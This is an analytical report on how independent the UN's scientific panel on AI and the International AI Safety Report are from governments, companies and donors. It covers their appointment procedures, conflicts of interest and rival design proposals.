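# Independence of international AI science panels from governments and industry

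## What the panels are and how influence can reach them

A science panel is a group of experts that summarises existing research for policymakers but does not make policy. Governments have relied on such panels for decades in climate, health, food and chemicals. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two international panels: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body (the UN Panel), and the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned (the Safety Report). The people who run them describe both as independent. In this report, a panel is independent if it can choose, weigh and publish evidence without direction from those with a stake in the result. Those parties include the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate those companies or hope to attract them.

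### The two AI panels and their older relatives

The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must present a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. It may also issue shorter briefs on single topics. The members wrote their first, preliminary report in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva.

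The Safety Report is older and dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to develop a shared account of what the most advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio appoints the writers, who numbered more than 30 for the 2026 edition. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts. The secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the work, is split between the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final say over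 scope, writers and wording.

So the same man decides the text of the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two of the UN Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel cited the Safety Report repeatedly in its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), for instance on the dilemma that policymakers must often act before good evidence exists. Agreement between the two panels is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

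Both had forerunners. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020, brought experts together in working groups and later merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, proposed a scientific panel in its 2024 final report.

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess the published literature rather than doing new research for the panel, and governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, as Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), whereas the UN Panel has to report every year.

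The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes outside scientists to review the studies on a substance or activity and place it in one of four groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable". The groups concern hazard, meaning how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. They do not rank how much cancer it causes at ordinary exposures, which is why processed meat is in the top group with tobacco smoking.

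### Where judgement enters

A science panel reviews existing research and reports what it shows as a whole. This work involves choices that the evidence does not determine, so two honest groups could produce quite different reports from the same research.

One way to influence a panel is through its scope. The General Assembly limited the UN Panel to non-military matters, so its first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The chair decides the Safety Report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped these from the second edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, and pointed to the UN Panel as a body that would consider the broader concerns. Both restrictions have a rationale, but they also determine which topics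 a minister who reads only one of the two reports will miss.

The writers then select studies. Much AI research first appears as preprints or company documents, and the Safety Report's 2024 rules accept sources without peer review if they are "high-quality", which leaves the writers to decide what qualifies. The UN Panel's members described a deeper problem: AI developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, five researchers at Umeå University (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) replied that the panel then based its own claims about AI capabilities heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". They cited benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete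 doubles every few months. That estimate comes from METR, a research group that does not build frontier models, so calling it "developer-adjacent" stretches the term. Even so, a panel whose members had no ties to any company would still depend on companies for much of its evidence.

Panel members also use judgement in a third place, the wording, as in the UN Panel's passage on jobs. Its members cited American data in which relative employment fell by roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data with effects near zero. They concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Other members could have written that the studies conflict, or that AI is already reducing young people's employment in the largest economy. All three statements have support in the same two findings, but each would give a labour minister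 a different idea of what to do.

Influence on what a report emphasizes is harder to detect. The UN Panel covered seven domains, including health, the economy, human rights and child safety. The "central warning" of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to its web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, which got thinner coverage, and that this matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The report has whole sections on languages, children and inequality, so whether the coverage was thinner is debatable. But the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so an outsider cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered ranking or just who was on the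 panel.

### Independent of whom

A panel can be independent of one party but rely heavily on another, so it makes little sense to call it independent without saying of whom. An AI panel might depend on any of four parties: governments, companies, donors and its host organisation.

States did not treat these sources of influence alike when they negotiated the UN Panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that independence from governments was the contentious part. The developing countries wanted states to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Northern governments opposed any such channel for state influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance. Governments were also wary of the UN itself, because its agencies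 compete for mandates and shrinking donor money. They wanted UN staff to stick to administration and logistics. This is the account of one participant, who represented one side, but it shows how states can all support a text in the name of independence while disagreeing on several points about what independence requires.

The four parties also overlap. Governments are among the UN Panel's donors. The Safety Report's host is part of the UK government, so independence from the host is nearly the same as independence from the UK.

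On the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because the same page credits industry leaders with valuable input and describes an advisory panel of country representatives, and the writers used comments where they saw a need. Officials can reasonably have meant only that nobody outside the writing team had the power to order a change, which is a valuable protection but much weaker than an absence of influence.

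### Bias, conflict of interest and appearance

Public arguments about panels tend to run together three things that call for different evidence.

Actual bias is a fault in judgement. An expert is biased, even with no money at stake, if they demand a replication of every study that contradicts their favourite theory but accept other studies on first reading.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could affect someone's judgement. An employee of an AI company who helps assess the safety of that company's models has a conflict of interest even if the assessment is fair.

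A panel appears to have a conflict when outsiders have reason to suspect such an interest, whether or not it exists. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported for the British outlet Byline Times that the UN Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. Whether these ties are a real conflict depends on who received what, and for which work. They are enough to create the appearance of one, because a reader who learns of them may reasonably wonder whether they influenced the panel's findings on those companies.

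Rules mostly deal with conflicts of interest, because people can list their interests but not their biases. Members of the UN Panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but disclosure doesn't remove bias. Recusal, which means stepping out of the work or decision in question, keeps the conflicted expert away from the text, but the panel then loses what that expert knows. This loss matters in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

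### Five channels

The choice of experts can shape a report before drafting begins, even if no one acts improperly. If those who select a panel favour researchers who study catastrophic failures, the report will probably give such failures more pages.

The secretariat works between meetings, when most members are back at their ordinary jobs. For the Safety Report, its staff recruit writers, collate the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. Someone who condenses thirty sets of comments into one paragraph can soften a finding or lose an objection, and the members may not notice. The UN says that its secretariat does not direct the UN Panel's scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. That rules out a veto, but a secretariat would normally influence findings through this kind of summarizing and editing.

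Funders rarely need to give instructions to influence a panel's work. A donor can earmark money for a brief on one subject, and that brief is then produced while a brief on another subject is not. Staff who need next year's grant may also avoid writing a sentence that would annoy the donor. Tucker and colleagues therefore want the UN Panel to rely on pooled or ring-fenced money, so that no government's support is tied to a particular output.

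Members' other ties include jobs, shares, research grants and organisations they have founded. By Oweke's count, four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main post at a large US technology company. Non-commercial ties can matter too. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. A member with a tie may be more sceptical than the others of a study that embarrasses their employer or undercuts a cause they support, and may press for the panel's report to describe its findings more tentatively.

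Open political pressure is the easiest kind of influence to see. A government can attack a panel in public, withdraw its funding or vote against its members. This pressure can change a panel's report even if the panel never gives in to a demand, because authors who expect an attack may soften the passage most likely to provoke one.

None of this amounts to capture, a lasting state in which a body serves the interests of those it ought to assess. A channel gives someone an opportunity to influence a panel, but showing that they used it requires further evidence. Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN Panel's report did not give donation amounts, conditions or declarations of individual members' interests, but added that these gaps are "not evidence of capture".

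That work draws on several kinds of evidence, each with limits. Founding texts and written rules record only what people agreed should happen. Staff lists, accounts and membership records show only who was in a position to influence a report. Case histories and internal company documents come closest to showing influence itself, but historians and courts mostly examine cases where something has already gone wrong, so this material is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Statisticians can compare hundreds of studies to see whether conclusions go with funding, but they can't easily tell whether the funding changed people's views or went to people who already agreed. Experiments can separate these two explanations, but usually with volunteers doing an artificial task. Journalists find undeclared ties, but they pick the ones that make a story. The AI record is also very short, with one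 report from the UN Panel and two full editions of the Safety Report, so much of the evidence has to come from climate, health, food and chemicals, where panels often had years for work that the UN Panel did in three months.

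## Theory: how far a panel should stand from governments

A group of academics could be almost entirely independent of governments if it wrote a report on AI unasked and posted it online, but ministers would then have little reason to read it. The contact with governments that gets a report used can also make people doubt it, and much of the theory of science panels starts from this problem.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

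Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that scientific information influences decisions only if the people deciding find it relevant, credible and legitimate. They published a journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, in 2003. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice that someone faces. It is credible to people who think it is technically sound, and legitimate to people who think the process that produced it was fair and took their interests and circumstances into account.

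Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so the same report can pass with one group and fail with another. State officials may trust a peer-reviewed survey of an aquifer while the farmers who live above it complain that the geologists don't know local conditions. Each judgement also has a threshold, and a report that falls below any one of them tends to fail however well it does on the others. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. Its intended readers, the governments in the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen and largely ignored it.

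To see why states use findings they helped to commission, suppose forty governments ask a panel whether AI will displace clerical workers within five years. Their labour ministries chose the question because they need the answer to set retraining budgets. Their officials comment on a draft and can check whether the experts considered informal work, which is common in many of their countries and missing from American payroll data. When the report comes out, these governments already know what is in it and can hardly object that they weren't consulted, even if they dislike the answer.

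The same comments create the doubt, because few readers can check how a panel interpreted several hundred studies. They judge instead by who took part, which organisation ran the work, and whether interested parties could have decided the result. If the panel calls the effect on clerical jobs "uncertain", an outsider can't tell whether the evidence is thin or a government with a large AI industry pressed for the word. A suspicious reader will discount the sentences around it too, including those no official changed. States can therefore damage a panel's credibility just by appearing to influence it. If they do push the wording away from the evidence, readers are right to trust the panel less.

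This trade-off doesn't always apply. Cash and colleagues found that farmers and water managers in southwest Nebraska told scientists what they wanted to know about their aquifer, such as what would happen if the authorities capped pumping. Federal and university researchers then built the models and kept their own peer review. Participation made the work more relevant and fairer without harming its credibility. Several districts in Texas, where managers had no such links to scientists, wanted to limit pumping but lacked models that would convince local people.

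The Nebraska farmers helped set the questions but did not write the answers. This suggests that a science panel could let governments shape its agenda with little harm, and that letting them shape its findings would be much more harmful. But Nebraska is a favorable example, because everyone above an aquifer has some interest in knowing how much water is left, whereas a government competing for AI investment may prefer not to hear certain answers.

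### The case for insulation

If states will misuse whatever control they have, a panel should keep them out even if that makes it somewhat less relevant. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, has made the best-documented version of this argument, about international organisations in general. His paper *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) put the blame on states, whereas earlier critics worried mostly that officials might pursue their own goals once nobody was watching. States set up an organisation because they share an aim, but circumstances later change and each state finds reasons to bend the organisation towards its national interest. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that someone makes a sensible commitment and later has an incentive to break it. Officials have less reason to stray, because their budgets and influence tend to grow if their organisation does its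 job well.

Lall doubted that writing independence into an international organisation's founding rules would work, since no central authority makes states obey them. He therefore scored autonomy separately on paper and in practice. An organisation scored higher if its staff drafted policies, budgets and agendas, if no single state could block a decision, and if some of its income came from sources other than states. He took the paper scores from charters and rules of procedure, and the practice scores from accounts and a survey of the heads of 53 organisations. He measured performance using ratings by five donor governments (Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK).

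Organisations with more autonomy in practice had better ratings from four of the five governments; the Danish ratings showed no clear link. Autonomy on paper had no statistically significant link with any of the ratings. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) repeated the analysis with 54 institutions and more years of data. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy in practice went with a move from the median rating to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in autonomy on paper went with a move to only the 52nd.

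Two food agencies in Rome, both with almost every state as a member, illustrate what he had in mind. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) allows its director-general to draft the budget and provides for majority votes. In practice, committees of state delegates draft the budget, and the governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus, which gives every state a veto. Food-producing countries blocked a global emergency reserve because they feared it would lower prices. At the World Food Programme, by contrast, staff write almost every proposal that goes to the board. During the Cold War they got projects approved in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. In the donors' ratings, the World Food Programme ranked 11th of 54 and the FAO 44th.

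None of the 54 institutions is a science panel. Many of them distribute aid or lend money, and the donors rated qualities such as results and financial management, not whether governments believed a finding. Some organisations may also have gained independence because they performed well. Lall tested for this and still found the link, but he acknowledged in the 2017 article that his test relied on an assumption he could not verify. His measure fits AI badly in one respect, because it treats any non-governmental income as a source of autonomy. An AI panel that replaced state grants with gifts from AI companies would score higher, yet it would depend on the firms whose products it assesses.

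Lall's findings on the sources of practical autonomy suggest mixed prospects for a panel. States find it hard to monitor institutions that run operations or allocate money, and these institutions had more autonomy. A panel's main product is a public text, which governments can easily monitor. But Lall also found that technical work protects an organisation, because governments struggle to see whom a proposal would favour, and assessing AI systems is technical work.

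### The case for involvement

People who want states inside the process can accept most of this evidence and use it to argue for including them. If formal rules don't keep states out, states will still influence a panel that excludes them on paper. Most of that influence will come from powerful states, which have money to offer and, in the case of AI, are home to the leading companies. A formal seat matters more to a small country, which has few other ways to be heard. Open procedures would also let outsiders see which government asked for which change.

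Experts have priorities too. They decide what to investigate as well as what the evidence shows, and nobody elected them. A panel could report accurately on the risks of frontier models when a health minister needs to know whether a diagnostic tool works in her country's languages. Cash and colleagues warned that developing countries may disregard even an assessment they find relevant and credible if they believe nobody considered their concerns. A government that has approved a sentence in a panel's report also can't easily dismiss it later in a negotiation.

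The failure of the Global Biodiversity Assessment is a good reason to ask governments what they need to know, but it doesn't justify letting them edit the answer. Government editing also slows assessments, which helps explain why the IPCC's cycle is long and why its biodiversity counterpart takes three years. Approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If an AI panel took three years to produce a report, few people would still be using the systems it described.

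### Designs for an AI panel

While states were negotiating the UN Panel, three Oxford-affiliated researchers proposed a design that gave both experts and states a role. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts to write the yearly report and a separate council of 40 states to approve it. Lall is also a leading critic of state interference, but the council would give states a formal way to influence the report.

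The committee would exclude anyone currently working for a government or company, or earning significant consulting income from one, but not former employees. Four working groups would supply it with material, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. The council would start from the experts' text. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority (27 of 40). This fits Lall's earlier work, in which consensus rules do damage by giving each state a veto.

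The council would still have considerable power. It would approve the list of experts before drafting began, and the finished report would need a two-thirds majority in the council. Fourteen states acting together could therefore withhold approval and use that threat to bargain for softer wording, although they would be far too few to amend a sentence. Morse and colleagues cited the state-run councils of the UN aviation and nuclear agencies as models. Those councils oversee technical standards, and a vote is a more natural way to decide what countries should do than to decide what a set of studies found.

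Morse and colleagues expect governments to pay more attention to a report they have approved, and expect the high threshold to protect the science. Evidence against this design would be governments often amending reports against the experts' advice, or voting for reports and then ignoring them. Neither expectation can be tested on the UN Panel, because states created it without such a council.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative proposed an earlier plan that would have separated the two functions completely, with two reports. For one, the UN would bring governments together in a slower process on broad policy questions. For the other, another organisation would use academic expertise to assess extreme risks more quickly, and would feed its work into the UN's. *How the global community can come together to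 understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, summarises the plan.

Candidate hosts for the faster report included the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body made up largely of academies and scientific unions. The institutes belong to governments and the OECD answers to its member states, while the Science Council is further from governments but lacks their direct access to policymakers.

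The plan assumes that one body can produce scientific findings quickly, that the other can win political acceptance for them, and that the findings will keep their authority when they pass from one to the other. The theory of Cash and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this, because it requires the same audience to find the same information relevant, credible and legitimate. Governments that had no part in the faster report might reject its findings when they reach the UN. The plan would fail at its central point if they did so repeatedly, but the objection would look weak if they used the findings as a shared basis for negotiation.

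The two existing panels only partly resemble this plan. The Safety Report concentrates on frontier risks, but the UN Panel also reports every year and needs no government's approval for its findings. Bengio is also a leader of both, so their record will provide little evidence of how two separate bodies would have worked.

In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke argued that too much government involvement compromises a panel's credibility and that complete isolation makes its findings irrelevant. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval. The UN Panel has no plenary, and states left its founding resolution vague, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must work out the rules themselves. Oweke thought they could earn legitimacy by deciding procedure openly, being visibly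 independent and including a range of perspectives in the reports. He expected credibility to depend on rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, and on keeping up with the technology.

His general claim that panels wither when they lose their balance is hard to test, because people can decide whether a panel was balanced after seeing whether it succeeded. The conditions he listed are easier to test. It would count against him if governments ignored the UN Panel even though it published clear rules, explained its choice of evidence and included diverse views, or if they made heavy use of a panel whose methods remained obscure.

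Oweke disagrees with Morse and colleagues about what makes a government accept a process as fair. The Oxford design gives states a vote. Under Oweke's conditions, states would have no power over the text, and the panel would earn their acceptance by showing its work and representing their circumstances. If he is right, the council of states is an unnecessary risk to credibility, but if he is wrong, the UN Panel may write careful reports that few governments feel obliged to use.

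Theory can't settle how far a panel should stand from governments, because it doesn't show how large the effects would be in any real panel. Cash and colleagues argued that thresholds exist and vary between issues and over time, but didn't say where they lie. Lall's percentiles describe the ratings of aid agencies and development banks. Nobody can use either source to calculate how many more governments would use an AI report after a two-thirds vote, or how many researchers would trust it less. Comparing existing panels helps only a little, because the IPCC differs from the UN Panel in its age, subject and years spent on each report, as well as in its government approval.

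## Founding texts: who nominates and appoints the experts

States had to decide how far the UN Panel would stand from governments without knowing how large the effects of that decision would be, and they settled much of it in one paragraph about appointments. Founding texts like this are good evidence of who has the formal power to propose, choose or refuse candidates. They reveal little about how people use that power, because a resolution would not record, for example, a minister's phone call to a UN official about a candidate.

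### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Paragraph 3 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend a list of 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women. He must also take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development, with "due consideration to nominations from Member States". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system can't serve.

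UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Applicants did not need a government's backing. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* required a form in English and a CV of at most three pages, and the position was unpaid. The UN counted more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, so about one in 65 got a seat.

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the UN Secretariat. Guterres called the review independent in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Lennon (2026), in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, reported for the UN's news service that his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists the nominees were chosen for their globally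 recognised expertise and that region and gender also counted.

In practice, Secretary-General Guterres chose the panel and the Assembly confirmed his choice. He announced his list of 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted eight days later. According to the UN record of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly voted on all 40 names at once, so a state that objected to one nominee had to weigh that objection against the other 39 and the delay of starting again. States also had only eight days to look into the nominees' careers.

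Governments still have some influence over the Secretary-General, because the Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the UK and the US each have a veto. States can also reconsider the UN Panel's terms of reference at a review in the Assembly session that begins in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end. Governments unhappy with the early reports could change the rules before they vote on a second list.

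The limit on nationality spread the seats across many countries. The list from IISD, a Canadian think tank, includes three countries with two members each (China, Germany and the United States) and 34 with one. But members don't always work in their home countries. The UN's *Panel Members* page shows eight people with posts at universities in the United States, only two of whom are listed as Americans. Hoda Heidari, who is listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis. They may know their home countries well, but they depend on American institutions for their jobs.

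Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed from one affiliation. The same limit stops any single company from holding more than two seats, but it doesn't cap the total held by all companies, since each company counts separately.

### How the clauses changed during 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. After the opening consultations, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed open nominations overseen by a selection committee. The first full text, the zero draft of 19 March, replaced this with a two-part panel. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly. The 20 appointed experts would have chosen the research topics and overseen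 every report.

The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two groups into a single panel of 40 and brought back a separate body to select its members. States would have elected ten members of this Independent Appointment Committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In the second revision, of 4 June, the negotiators dropped the committee and gave the selection to the Secretary-General, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted. He kept that role, and the negotiators then argued over what limits to place on his choice.

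| Text (2025) | Nominations the Secretary-General must duly consider | Limits on membership |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June | From states and from others | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | From states and from others | Two per nationality; no UN employees |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Clause absent | Two per affiliation; no UN employees |
| Final text, 26 August | From states | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

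Small changes of wording may have given the Assembly more power over appointments. In the UN text of the second revision, the Secretary-General's recommendation was a "closed list", which suggests that the Assembly could only accept or reject it as a whole. Neither the UN text of the third revision nor the final resolution includes the word "closed", so the Assembly could perhaps have removed a name. The record of the February meeting shows no attempt to do so.

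The fourth revision of the UN text replaced the clause on government nominations with a reference to countries at different levels of technological development. Less than six weeks later the clause was back, next to the new reference but without the words "and other nominations". On paper, this gave government nominees a status that nominees of universities or charities don't have. It looks like a concession to the developing countries, but the drafts don't record who asked for which changes.

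The G77 and China had pressed, against opposition from northern countries, for the larger role in nominations that Oweke described in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Iran went further than most. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports that the Iranian delegation held that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and that other states quietly agreed.

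The second revision drew objections from both sides of this argument. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, called the new appointment process more "state-centric" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) and asked for a broader role for outsiders. It also reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft because they put member states first in AI governance.

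The label "state-centric" does not fit the text well, since states kept only the right to nominate experts and the final vote. Campaigners lost a body separate from the Secretary-General, and developing countries lost their say in who selects the experts. Both changes gave the Secretary-General more control over the selection.

The outcome seems to have satisfied the developing countries. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered on the day of the vote, the G77 credited Guterres with seeking broad geographical representation, backed his list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

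### Complaints about transparency

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Her government also opposed the panel on broader grounds, but others had worried about openness before the call for candidates began. Rahimi-Midani warned in September 2025 that powerful states could still influence appointments quietly, and complained that civil society, academics and companies had been invited to only two short sessions in eight months of negotiations. The calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page also shows two sessions for these groups, compared with twelve for states.

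Guterres answered doubts about the selection by pointing to the open call, the large number of candidates and the review by three UN bodies. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that he picked acquaintances. The member states, including the United States, had also accepted the procedure by consensus in August 2025.

Neither Guterres's statement nor the UN's FAQ names the reviewers, describes how they scored candidates, or identifies the members whom governments had nominated. Calling the review "independent" is also generous, because one of the three reviewing bodies belongs to the Secretariat that Guterres runs. The three bodies now supply the secretariat for the panel whose members they helped choose.

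The missing list of government nominees matters most here, because without it outsiders cannot tell what "due consideration" meant in practice. The resolution allowed the Secretary-General to read and then reject every government's nominations, or to accept each government's preferred candidate. Either approach would be expected to produce a panel with only one member from most of the countries represented. The UN could clear up much of this by publishing who nominated each member.

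### The Safety Report: a chair and his advisers

The Safety Report had no open call and no vote. The UK chose Bengio as chair, which gave one government more power over the report's leadership than any single state has over the UN Panel, but Bengio then had the power to pick the writers.

Other governments take part as advisers. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* listed 33 seats in July 2025, one for each of the 30 nations invited to the Bletchley summit and one each for the EU, the OECD and the UN. Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone, so the panel had 31 advisers.

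Judging by their job titles, 16 of the 31 advisers were national officials, such as Canada's Chief Science Advisor and a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Three more were officials of the EU, the OECD and the UN, bringing the total to 19 officials, or 61%. Nine worked outside government: professors from Brazil, Chile, China and India, heads of research organisations in Germany, Indonesia and Spain, and executives at companies in Japan and Mexico.

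The other three are harder to classify. The Dutch adviser worked for the government's scientific council, the Ukrainian chaired an expert committee on AI development, and the Rwandan ran a technology policy centre. If all three count as officials, the share rises to 71%. Some of the other classifications are also debatable. The Chinese professor, Yi Zeng, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. The South Korean adviser is listed with the same title and ministry as the Nigerian one, which is probably a copying error, so that adviser may not be an official.

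Most governments sent their own staff. But these officials advise Bengio and cannot outvote him, so even as a majority they have less formal power than a single official with a veto would. They must also promote the findings at home, which may be easier for a ministry official than for a professor.

States vote on who sits on the UN Panel but have no formal part in its drafting, whereas most states have no say over who writes the Safety Report but can comment on its drafts. Some people have held roles in both. Balaraman Ravindran was India's adviser to the Safety Report and is now a member of the UN Panel. Gill held the UN's advisory seat on the Safety Report and coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

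### Elected selectors at the IPCC

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Governments also elect the Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the work between meetings of governments. The Bureau members responsible for each part of an assessment select its authors from the nominees, and may add other experts whom they know through their publications. They must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and for a mix of newcomers and experienced authors.

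Governments therefore elect the Bureau, and the Bureau chooses the authors. A government can decline to nominate a scientist it dislikes, but an observer organisation can nominate her instead, and her government cannot remove her once the Bureau has selected her. The abandoned appointment committee would have brought the UN Panel closer to this model, since states would have elected half of the selectors.

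The UN Panel protects experts at the application stage and the IPCC at the selection stage. A scientist out of favour at home can enter the UN Panel more easily than the IPCC, because she can apply without anyone's approval. Scientists who know the field select the IPCC's experts, whereas three organisations with their own interests in AI policy reviewed the UN candidates. However, governments elect the IPCC's Bureau, so a scientist who wants a seat on it needs a government's support.

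### The case of Andrei Neznamov

Ukraine abstained in February because the list included Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics whom Russia nominated. According to his UN profile, he is Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

Ukraine's delegate told the Assembly that the close links of the nominee, Andrey Neznamov, with Russian institutions and his role in managing a state-owned bank raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have objected to any Russian nominee, but the ties are a matter of public record. ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020) described him as a co-author of Russia's national AI strategy, and at that time he ran a Sberbank centre that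 did data research for state bodies.

Nothing in resolution 79/325 made Neznamov ineligible. The only employer it rules out is the UN system, so government officials and employees of state companies can serve. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, but no clause disqualifies them for having one. Guterres promised in February that all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". That describes how they are supposed to act on the panel, since many of them have employers with a stake in AI. The Oxford design by Morse and colleagues would have kept Neznamov off its main committee because he is a company employee.

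There is a reasonable case for including him. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which Russia then belonged, had chosen him to chair a group that consulted governments, scientists and businesses on AI regulation, so his expertise was recognised abroad. A ban on members with ties to a state would also exclude people nobody objected to, such as Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu, who works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

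The better argument against him is that a manager at a Russian state bank would take a much greater risk by contradicting his government in a UN report than Matsuo, who could probably do so and keep his career. But a rule based on that difference would require UN officials to judge how free each member is to speak at home, and it is hard to imagine the General Assembly agreeing to such a rule.

In December 2025, while the choice of members was still pending, Russia's Foreign Ministry reviewed how "to defend Russia's approaches" to AI in international negotiations and gave special attention to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). This is evidence of a motive to influence the panel, which other foreign ministries surely have too, but it does not show that anyone gave Neznamov instructions.

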